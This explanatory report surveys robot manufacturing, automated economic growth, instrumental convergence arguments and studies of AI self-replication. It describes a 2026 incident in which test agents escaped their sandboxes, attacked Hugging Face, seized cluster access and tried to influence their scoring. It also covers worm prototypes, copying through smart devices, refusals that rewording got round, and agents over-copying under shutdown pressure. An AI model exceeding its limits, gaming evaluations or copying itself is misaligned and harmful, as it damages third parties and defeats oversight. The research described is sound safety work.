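Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to service work in places such as shops, amusement parks and public transport. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026. Most humanoids in factories and warehouses are still on trial. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, a Reuters report, says that the technology has not yet proved commercially viable and that Chinese regulators are examining how much of the demand depends on state-backed projects.

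UBTECH's sales grew twentyfold, faster than any serious estimate of how quickly robots could copy themselves. This was possible because humanoids still use a tiny share of the world's motors, batteries and chips, so manufacturers can divert parts from other products. As the number of robots grows, the supply of parts will have to grow too, and the speed of replication will then depend on how fast industry as a whole can reproduce itself.

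### How fast could a robot economy double?

Industry as a whole already reproduces itself with human workers, and some researchers now ask how fast it would grow if robots replaced them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined this question in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI first to direct human workers and later to run factories in which robots do all the physical work. They estimate that such factories could copy themselves about once a year with present-day manufacturing technology. They expect much faster copying only at a later stage, with molecular manufacturing of the kind Drexler proposed.

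Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, tried to give this a firmer basis in a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used government input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs an economy uses to produce each commodity. From these he calculated how quickly all the machines together could produce a second set, including the mines and power stations that support them.

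A simple example shows why the whole chain matters. Suppose one robot can assemble two robots in a year, or else produce the materials and parts for two. Each new robot then costs half a robot-year of assembly and half a robot-year of other work, one robot-year in all. If every new robot starts work at once, the population grows at a rate r of 1 per year, and its doubling time is

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69 / r

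or about eight months. If assembly became ten times faster, the cost would fall to 0.55 robot-years and the doubling time to about four and a half months. Even instant assembly could not bring it much below four months, because the other work would still take half a robot-year. A factory that turns out a robot every ten minutes speeds up only one step in the chain.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In a later part of the series, he considers ways to go faster, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and production methods that use more labour, since robots would make labour cheap. He also searches US tables back to 1947 for the cheapest way of making each commodity. His central estimate for the maximum growth rate is then between 1 and 2 per year,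 or a doubling every four to eight months.

If the world's 5 million industrial robots doubled in number every year, there would be about 5 billion in ten years. At the growth rate of the past seven years, there would be about 13 million.

These estimates assume that AI can do all the mental work in the economy and robots all the physical work, which factory trials have not come close to showing. They also describe an economy organized for growth. The actual US economy produces too many consumer goods and too little metal and machinery for that, so Binder calculates a separate transition in which each industry can expand only as fast as the others supply it. He finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

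Chips might be a tighter constraint. A reader commenting on the first part had expected advanced chip factories to be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital within a year, but still thought fast growth likely. The reply distinguishes between growth that starts from today's equipment, which chip factories might well slow, and growth in an economy that already has the best mix of equipment for expanding. Binder's first estimate concerns the second case, so the objection doesn't apply to his calculation. But the world would have to start from today's equipment, and input-output tables cannot show how quickly engineers or AI systems could build chip factories if they tried to go faster than anyone has attempted.

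Many economists expect much less. Binder cites Daron Acemoglu among those who foresee a gain of a few percentage points at best. Part of the disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. If it does, economic theory allows very fast growth. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can self-replicate, would raise the growth rate dramatically even if people still did all the research. They are less sure that automating research alone would do so.

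A listener to Forethought's podcast episode with Binder raised what may be the best objection, that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Growth could be slower than the maximum rate because governments could restrict new mines and power stations, and owners might prefer to spend their profits on something other than more robots. Binder replies to this kind of argument that competition would make restraint unstable, because a country that held back would fall behind one that did not. That seems plausible between rivals, but it is a political prediction, and his tables do not cover politics.

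An economy of this kind would not need free-range replicators. Each robot could remain as dependent on deliveries as a welding arm and be unable to copy itself alone, but other robots would make the deliveries. Today people can stop robots from multiplying by refusing to make chips, drive lorries or repair the machines. In a fully automated economy they would lose that form of control and would have to rely on laws, ownership and the machines following instructions.

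## 1961–2026: From fixed programs to machines that choose their own means and goals

Whether people could control a fully automated economy would depend partly on how much its robots decided for themselves. Since 1961, engineers have let robots make more and more decisions, but nearly all of these are about how to do a job that people have chosen.

### From recordings to plans

The first industrial robot, the Unimate, made almost no decisions. Its American inventor, George Devol, applied for a patent in 1954. According to the Henry Ford museum's record of the document, *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*, he designed these machines for repetitive, exhausting and dangerous work. General Motors installed the first one in New Jersey in 1961, where it lifted red-hot car parts out of a casting machine and dropped them into cooling liquid. To program an arm like this, a worker moved its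 gripper through the job while a magnetic drum recorded the positions, which the arm then repeated. The recording had no instructions for a crooked or missing part, so people had to make sure every part was in the right place.

Cameras let robots decide where to close their grippers. In the late 1970s General Motors researchers built Consight, a system that picked up castings lying at any angle on a moving conveyor. It projected a line of light across the belt, and a casting passing underneath shifted part of the line. A computer used the shifted part to work out where the casting was and which way it pointed, then sent the arm to that spot. People still decided which parts the robot should pick up and where it should put them.

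Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, could also choose the order of its actions. Its programmers gave it a list of possible actions, with the conditions each one required and the changes it would make. If somebody told it to push a box off a platform, its planning program searched for a sequence in which each action's conditions would be met. The robot would push a ramp across the room to the platform, drive up it, and then push the box off. Nobody had written that sequence, but people had written every action in it and set the goal. They had also furnished the rooms with simple blocks that the robot's camera could recognise.

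Robots that run on general AI models don't need such a list. These models learn from pictures and text on the web and from recordings of robots at work, and they turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its model RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested a newer model, π0.5, on household jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. The model first generates the next step as text, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it. Once the training data covered about 100 homes, the robot did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a version that had also trained in that home. The company said the robot still often made mistakes, both in choosing steps and in carrying them out.

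With a robot like this, a person says "clean the bedroom" and the model decides which things are out of place, where they belong and how to hold them. The person still chooses the goal, but the instruction leaves many more decisions to the robot than a recorded path does.

### Safety rules for a known task

Robot safety rules developed around machines more like the Unimate. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other its installation. Before the robot starts work, the company that installs it has to list its tasks, the limits of its workspace and the foreseeable ways people might misuse it, then choose safeguards for each hazard. This works well for a welding arm but is much harder for a factory robot that will attempt whatever a worker asks, because nobody can list its tasks in advance.

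The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, due to apply from January 2027, adds duties for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means behaviour that can change through learning. The manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise from changes it can foresee. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space" and record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If a safety function depends on self-evolving machine learning, an independent body must assess it.

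A limit on the task is useful if the robot is only learning to grip bolts better, but it restricts very little if the defined task is "help the operator". The movement limit is more dependable because engineers can enforce it with a fence, or with a separate controller that stops the motors at a boundary whatever the AI model outputs. The same is true of limits on speed and force, but neither kind would stop a robot from slowly and gently pouring the wrong chemical into a tank. Under either set of rules, a robot that assembled another robot would be doing ordinary assembly work.

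### Copying as a means to other goals

Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that never giving a machine the goal of copying itself would not be enough to prevent self-replication. He wrote that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers took special precautions, would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, in order to play better chess.

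The argument has four steps:

1. A system has some goal and chooses actions according to how well they serve it.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more time, more computing power and more materials, and hard to reach after somebody has switched the system off.
3. A copy with the same goal can use extra resources, and can continue if the original stops.
4. A sufficiently capable system will therefore tend to copy itself, unless its other goals or its surroundings make copying a bad choice.

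The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called it instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means. His list includes self-preservation and acquiring resources, and a machine can further both by copying itself. He also argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily give up a silly goal.

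If they are right, copying needs only operational autonomy, because it would be a means to a goal that people had set.

A simple calculation shows when copying would help. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system working alone has a 10% chance of completing a hard task, using ten copies raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 65%. If copying is forbidden and there is a 20% chance that people notice and stop every copy, the overall chance is 52%, still about five times higher than working alone. But for an easy task that the system has a 99% chance of completing alone, the same risk of discovery would lower the chance of success to about 80%. A system that selected actions only by their chance of success would therefore have a reason to copy itself for the hard task but not for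 the easy one.

Critics have attacked several of the steps. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote in 2019 that the drive to survive and dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines would have it only if people built it in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell usually answers that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so staying switched on is part of the task. This answers Zador and LeCun on motive, but a robot would also have to foresee the shutdown and know how to prevent it.

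Drexler's objection resembles his case for the nanofactory. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a collection of AI services could do everything people want, each with a limited task and budget and an end point. A service that translates a document and then stops would gain little from copying itself. His argument depends on developers keeping tasks short, but they have commercial reasons to sell agents that work on large projects for days.

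The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which actions rationality alone would favour. He found that the agent would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources. However, developers train real AI systems to finish difficult tasks rather than giving them random desires, and the calculation suggests that extra copies help most with such tasks.

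A more practical objection is that physical machines are hard to copy. A welding arm with the goal of getting more welding done would need motors, chips and bearings to build a second arm, and ordering one would be far easier. Software is much easier to copy, so instrumental convergence is a more immediate concern for AI programs than for robots.

### What happened in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually detailed record of how AI agents choose their means. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. The agents had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They ran in separate, closed-off computers and were not allowed to contact each other or use the internet.

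Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that each agent had instructions to use only one specified weakness in the software. The exercises' creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

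The agents had been given both of the limits in the EU regulation, a defined task and, in effect, a defined movement space, and they exceeded both. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they gained control of servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

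Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest. Most of the 100 were still trying to pass the test, though an agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
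| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they fit what a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026), that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

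According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The agents had found a way to work out the hidden answers within hours, but they assumed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The agents had a dangerous amount of freedom in choosing their means, but their goal was still the one they had been given. They were like a self-driving car that is asked to go to the airport, finds the road closed, and drives there through people's gardens. The agents' reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and others were doing it too.

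Some evidence suggests that the agents' goals also changed. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes, and found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. Some gave up their own chance of success by submitting their work early so that a hidden program could send back information to help the others learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that gave the intellectual value of a tool as one reason for building it.

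This evidence is harder to interpret. The agents may have treated requests from others as instructions, and a researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents in some settings. The group's goal was also closely related to the original one, since the agents it was trying to help also had tests to pass. One investigator wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader commenting on a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a simpler explanation, that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were all ways to complete the task. That explains most of the behaviour, but it less easily explains why some agents sacrificed their own results. A few refused to take part, even though helping would have served the same goal.

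OpenAI had started the tens of thousands of agents itself, so the incident was not self-replication. But it gives some support to Omohundro's argument about why copies would be useful. The agent that set up the main message board was running out of budget when it met another with the same task and more budget left. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second continued the work and gave assignments to hundreds of others. Difficulty also mattered, since 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident.

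OpenAI ran the tests without many of its usual safeguards, and the same behaviour is much rarer under ordinary conditions. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during these exercises and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. A company that runs enough agents would still see some cases.

### Does a dangerous replicator need to choose goals?

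The agents caused harm without clearly choosing new goals, and a replicator could do the same with no intelligence at all. Some people disagree, arguing that grey goo would have to include artificial intelligence. They accept that a simple machine might copy itself and that copying errors could make the problem worse. Suppose a machine has instructions to drive one kilometre west, build a copy and repeat. If an error changes the kilometre to a metre, the machines will fill the same stretch of land with a thousand times as many copies. But people could still pick up these machines and scrap them. On this view, the machines would need intelligence to defeat defenders for good, because they would have to find new materials, avoid capture and outwit humanity. The danger would then be the familiar one of AI whose goals conflict with ours, and research on that problem could also prevent grey goo.

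Self-replicators can spread widely without intelligence. The plague bacterium killed an estimated third to half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351, although it could not plan and was much less intelligent than the people it infected. A simple computer worm spreads in a similar way, by repeating a fixed procedure on every vulnerable machine it reaches. Its author needs skill to write it, but does not need to guide it after its release.

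Defenders of the argument can reply that Europe survived the plague. They think a mindless replicator could cause a catastrophe, but that human extinction would require outwitting the survivors. This is reasonable for replicators that people have time to fight. It is less convincing for something like Freitas's grey dust, which could block all direct sunlight within hours of its detection and would not have to outwit anybody if no defence was ready. Nobody knows how to build the metabolism and shell that grey dust would need, but those are problems of chemistry rather than intelligence.

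Intelligence would still help a replicator spread. A machine that can choose its means might shorten its doubling time by finding new supplies, or lengthen its average life by hiding from the clean-up crew. It could make up for a missing capability, for example by persuading people to deliver parts. The ability to choose goals would not in itself change either time, but it could lead a machine with a harmless assignment to start copying itself for purposes nobody gave it.

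### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want developers to stop before machines reach that point. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people increase as users give up more control. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which the agents attacked 17 months later. The paper divides AI agents into five levels.

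| Level | What the AI model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | How the program runs |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How a prepared function runs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
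| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | None of the above |

Shakey, with its fixed list of actions, would be close to the fourth level. At that level developers can still block a dangerous action by leaving it off the list, but an agent that writes its own code can create actions they never considered. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". This ability lets a program choose its means, but not its goals, and even their example of a fully autonomous program starts with a user's request. The ban they propose would therefore apply well before a machine could choose its own goals.

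They support their case by examining how greater autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. Privacy and security get worse, for instance, while efficiency could improve or decline. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Their evidence comes mostly from research literature, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, so it shows how harm could happen but not how often it does. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

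Mitchell and colleagues cite supporters of full autonomy who say it could help scientists understand human intelligence or counteract human error. These supporters also say that artificial general intelligence, which might help with climate change and hunger, would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. Their answer seems right as far as it goes, since most of those benefits would come from the machine's intelligence rather than its freedom to ignore limits.

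Driverless taxis are better evidence against the general claim that risk rises with autonomy. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company has an interest in that result, but the difference is large. But a taxi has a narrow task and can't program itself to do another, so this result does not undermine the proposed ban on agents that write code without limits.

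Autonomy is also only part of the risk. According to the paper, an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Doing so takes only one prewritten function, which is well below the top level of autonomy. An agent that writes code may be harmless if its computer is properly isolated, but OpenAI found that keeping a computer isolated is difficult.

Human control is also limited by how much people can read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI now has AI monitors alert its staff when an agent does something dangerous. It eventually wants the most serious cases to trigger a shutdown without human approval.

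## 1988–2026: Software that copies itself

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. According to Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?*, the program spread so quickly that many infected machines slowed to a stop. Hindustan Times' *What does the world’s first AI worm mean for you?* adds that a single email could take days to send. By a common estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online.

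Morris had tried to avoid overloading computers. When the worm reached one, it checked whether another copy was already running there and usually stopped if so. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking a running copy, so Morris programmed it to stay anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same computer. If 700 arrived at one computer, about 100 would stay. The damage came mostly from a badly chosen number, as with the imagined machine that drives a metre instead of a kilometre before it builds a copy.

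The Morris worm could not learn or plan, and it ran only on the few kinds of computer it was written for. Within days, programmers analyzed it and published fixes, which stopped every copy because they all worked the same way. An AI agent might look for another way in after a fix, or work out how to use a type of computer its author had never seen.

### What an AI agent has to copy

A worm is one small program, but an AI agent that runs on its own language model has to copy three things. The largest is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The others are the programs that run the model and let it use tools, and the instructions that tell the agent what to do. If the instructions to make further copies are missing, the new agent may work perfectly but will not copy itself.

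*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of one mid-sized model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much data would take 16 minutes over a fast office connection of one gigabit a second, or 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second. The receiving computer also needs enough graphics memory to run the model, which in this case means two H100s, expensive chips made for data centres.

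Alibaba publishes these weights, so anyone can download them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. An agent that runs on GPT or Claude only sends text to those servers and receives text back, so it would have to steal its own weights before it could copy them.

An AI agent could also copy itself without copying its model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that a few text files define an agent of the popular OpenClaw type, while a separate model does the reasoning. Such an agent can replicate by copying those files, though it then relies more on outside resources. Morris II, a worm that researchers built in a controlled environment in 2024, copies even less, since it is only a piece of text that AI email assistants reproduce in the messages they write.

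| Software | What it copies | What must already be there |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Its own code | Computers of the right type |
| Morris II | A short text | AI assistants that other people run |
| OpenClaw-type agent | A few text files | The agent software and an account with a model provider |
| Agent with its own model | Weights, programs and instructions | A computer with enough memory, usually on graphics chips |

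A smaller copy depends more on resources that someone else controls. If an agent's copies all use one company's model, the company can stop them by closing their accounts, much as operators can stop a broadcast architecture by switching off the transmitter. The author's reply to a reader of *Personality self-replicators* predicts that early cases will use leading commercial models, but the essay also predicts that agents will increasingly run open models themselves. Closing accounts would not stop those agents, but they would have to move the model's weights to copy themselves.

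### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether AI agents could obtain resources, copy themselves to new computers and adjust to obstacles without human help. It called this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. METR gave four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, 12 tasks that an agent doing this might face. These ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up a language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

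In December 2024, Fudan University in Shanghai announced a much stronger result in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, an open model from Meta made working copies of itself in five of ten trials, and one from Alibaba did so in nine. OpenAI and Google had given their own models the lowest risk rating for self-replication, and the Fudan team said it had followed the companies' methods. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of the 32 systems the university tested that year copied themselves.

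The task was easier than the title suggests. The AI systems were told to start a running copy of themselves on the local device, and they already had all the access they needed. One trial failed because the system accidentally shut itself down. Critics noted that the task took about 30 steps of a kind that language models do well, and that computer viruses had copied themselves for decades.

When a file was missing or other software got in the way, the systems searched the computer for information, stopped the conflicting programs or restarted the machine. The Morris worm could not have worked around problems this way. But the test left out everything an agent would need before it could start copying, such as access to somebody else's computer.

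In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a much broader test, *RepliBench*. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five models on 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, setting up on new computers, and staying on them. They concluded that the models could not yet replicate fully but were getting better at parts of the job. One obstacle was the identity checks that companies often require before renting out computers. The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running for a long time.

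The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups. A task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with only a 7% chance of success per attempt would score about 50%.

Black and colleagues also tested the tasks separately. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of four necessary steps would complete all four about 6% of the time, so an agent can score well on individual tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence.

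The AI Security Institute reported that the success rate in its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It thinks the consequences of autonomous replication could range from something like a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

### The first complete runs

Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, combined the steps in May 2026. A run counted as a success only if the agent broke into another computer, installed a working copy of a model there and confirmed that the copy answered. The agent and its target ran as two separate systems on an isolated network. The researchers planted one weakness in each target and gave the agent the target's location.

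The Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Qwen agents copied themselves.

| Model | What it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
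| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The success rate without refusals better shows what a model could do for a determined attacker, because the refusals were inconsistent and rewording the request could get round them. Anyone with an open model can also remove its safety training. The rate for all runs better shows what the models did with these particular instructions. Because each model had only 36 runs, the true rates without refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and from 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4.

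Claude had the highest success rate, 81%, but its offspring was a Qwen agent, so this figure does not measure self-replication. Qwen's own success rate in the same test was 19%. The C-shaped xenobots also did not copy themselves, because their offspring were plain balls. Only the Qwen models reproduced in von Neumann's sense, by passing on the parent's whole description.

Breaking in was usually easier than installing a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but left a working copy in only six. Its successor, released three months later, failed at the last steps much less often. Breaking in was easier partly because the targets had planted weaknesses, so the test is better evidence about installing a model than about getting into a well-run computer system.

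The group also started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented computer in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a computer in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each target had a different weakness. However, the group had arranged for every copy to find its next target under the same name. The chain shows that copies can make further copies, but not how reliably. If each step had a 33% chance of success, only about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps with one try at each.

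Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes his view that the result might look far less frightening in a business network with even moderate monitoring. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes to each new computer would attract attention. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the researchers had told the models to reproduce and that the models had not decided to do so themselves.

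Air and colleagues admit that the targets lacked ordinary defences, and that finding suitable computers on the real internet would probably be the hardest part. But they argue that the copying could escape detection. The computers that could run a copy belong largely to organisations that work with AI, which move files of this size all the time. A hospital would probably notice 100 gigabytes arriving at a server that normally handles appointments, but that server would be unlikely to have the right chips. The agents also did not always use the same method, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while businesses take a median of 10 days to notice an intruder.

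Without any suggestion from the researchers, some agents noticed that the model was publicly available and had the target download it from Hugging Face instead of sending the weights themselves. A copy made this way depends less on its parent and more on Hugging Face, which could block the download.

### A worm that uses its victims' chips

In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow described a prototype AI worm (results summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 467*). The worm ran an open model from 2025, which fits on a single data-centre chip, on computers it had taken over. It therefore did not need an account with an AI company, and no provider could cut it off. The researchers tested it on an isolated network and left some details out of the published paper.

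The worm found about 80% of the weaknesses, used about 53% of those it found, and copied itself in 88% of the times it got in. Multiplying the three gives an overall rate of about 37%. The copying step had the highest rate partly because the researchers supplied ready-made tools for it.

A 37% chance would be more serious if many copies tried the same computer. Five independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. The researchers make a similar argument, that a swarm can succeed where a single attempt might fail. But attempts by identical models are unlikely to be independent, because if one copy cannot recognise a weakness, the others often will not either. Extra copies therefore help less than this calculation suggests, though they probably still help somewhat, since the model's answers vary between attempts.

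Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that people may need to release AI agents of their own onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Drexler proposed the same kind of defence against runaway nanomachines, and Joy's reply to him applies here too. Software with permission to enter any computer and remove things from it could do a lot of damage if it made a mistake or an attacker took it over.

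### Television boxes and smart ovens

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether AI models could spread without using a data centre, through cheap connected devices, which are far more common than powerful chips. Several news reports described the experiments as a single demonstration of an AI worm. Formosa Deportiva, for example, describes a program that spread by itself through smart televisions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* makes clear that the tests were separate and that none showed this.

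In one test, Anthropic examined whether cheap devices could run a model at all. It bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Because each box held only part of the model, all 15 had to be working. If each were on 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be on at once only 21% of the time.

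In another test, a small model with 9 billion parameters had to get itself running on nine types of unfamiliar equipment. It succeeded on eight, including developer boards, Apple computers and data-centre chips. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, it took 28 to 51 hours, and a larger model took 71 to 150.

Copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts did better. Centrum.cz reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. A check on the weights, meant to enforce the safety measure that Freitas and Merkle called immutability, would have missed this improvement because the weights stayed the same from one generation to the next. The notes let agents pass on what they had learned, whereas bacteria mostly depend on random mutations to improve. This resembles the case of the defective lever that passes on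 its own defect, except that the inherited change was useful.

The test that came closest to a worm used eight simulated Android devices on a closed network in Google's cloud. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers had left the devices without password protection. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices. None of the small open models completed the sequence on its own.

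The models small enough to fit on the devices could not organise the spread, which required a large model that did not fit. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, gives Anthropic's forecast that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Extending that trend by a few months is reasonable for the models, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen on real devices, many of which have passwords, little memory and owners who unplug them. A worm must copy itself faster than it is removed, and if it needs a day or two to set itself up, owners have plenty of time to remove it by accident.

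Criminals took control of more than 2 million devices, mostly unbranded television boxes, in a network called Kimwolf. Anthropic also estimated that a successful outbreak in a similar network could reach about 133,000 copies of a model, or one for every 15 devices, but the network's total computing power would equal at most about 40 H100 chips. Renting that much would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give.

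Together, the worm's 133,000 rogue agents would do no more thinking than a modest rented cluster. Their number is a good measure of how hard the worm would be to clean up, but not of what it could achieve. Kimwolf's owners did not need intelligent boxes to make money from them, and an AI worm could do similar damage with very little thinking per device.

### Whether agents try to copy themselves

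All these tests measured capability, which is whether a system can copy itself if it tries. They did not measure propensity, which is whether it tends to try. The two can vary independently, and propensity is harder to test because researchers cannot measure it by telling the system to copy itself.

Zhang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had 21 models each manage an online service on a group of computers. The agents could start extra copies of the service. In the first setting, the service was overloaded, and the agent had to bring the load back to normal. Its instructions did not mention copying. Two extra copies were enough, so the researchers counted how often an agent made more than two. Each model had ten trials.

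Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made at least one copy in every trial, but Qwen always made too many, 66 in total, while Claude never made more than two in a trial. A test that recorded only whether copying succeeded would have rated them the same. GPT-4o made too many in only one trial, but it made 38 copies in total, so at least 20 came from that trial.

In the second setting, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process repeatedly shut down copies of it. Claude Sonnet 4 now made more copies than necessary in nine of ten trials, and Qwen2.5-72B in none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models tend towards uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure, and that a threat to an agent's existence can override its safety training.

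The counts are useful, but "self-replication" is a strong word for them. The agents started copies with a standard command, on computers they had permission to use, just as an engineer adds servers to an overloaded website. An inexperienced engineer might also add too many. The Claude and GPT models ran on their companies' own servers, so copying the service did not copy their weights. The second setting also made continued operation part of the job, so an agent that created more copies was following instructions, perhaps clumsily, and did not have to want to survive.

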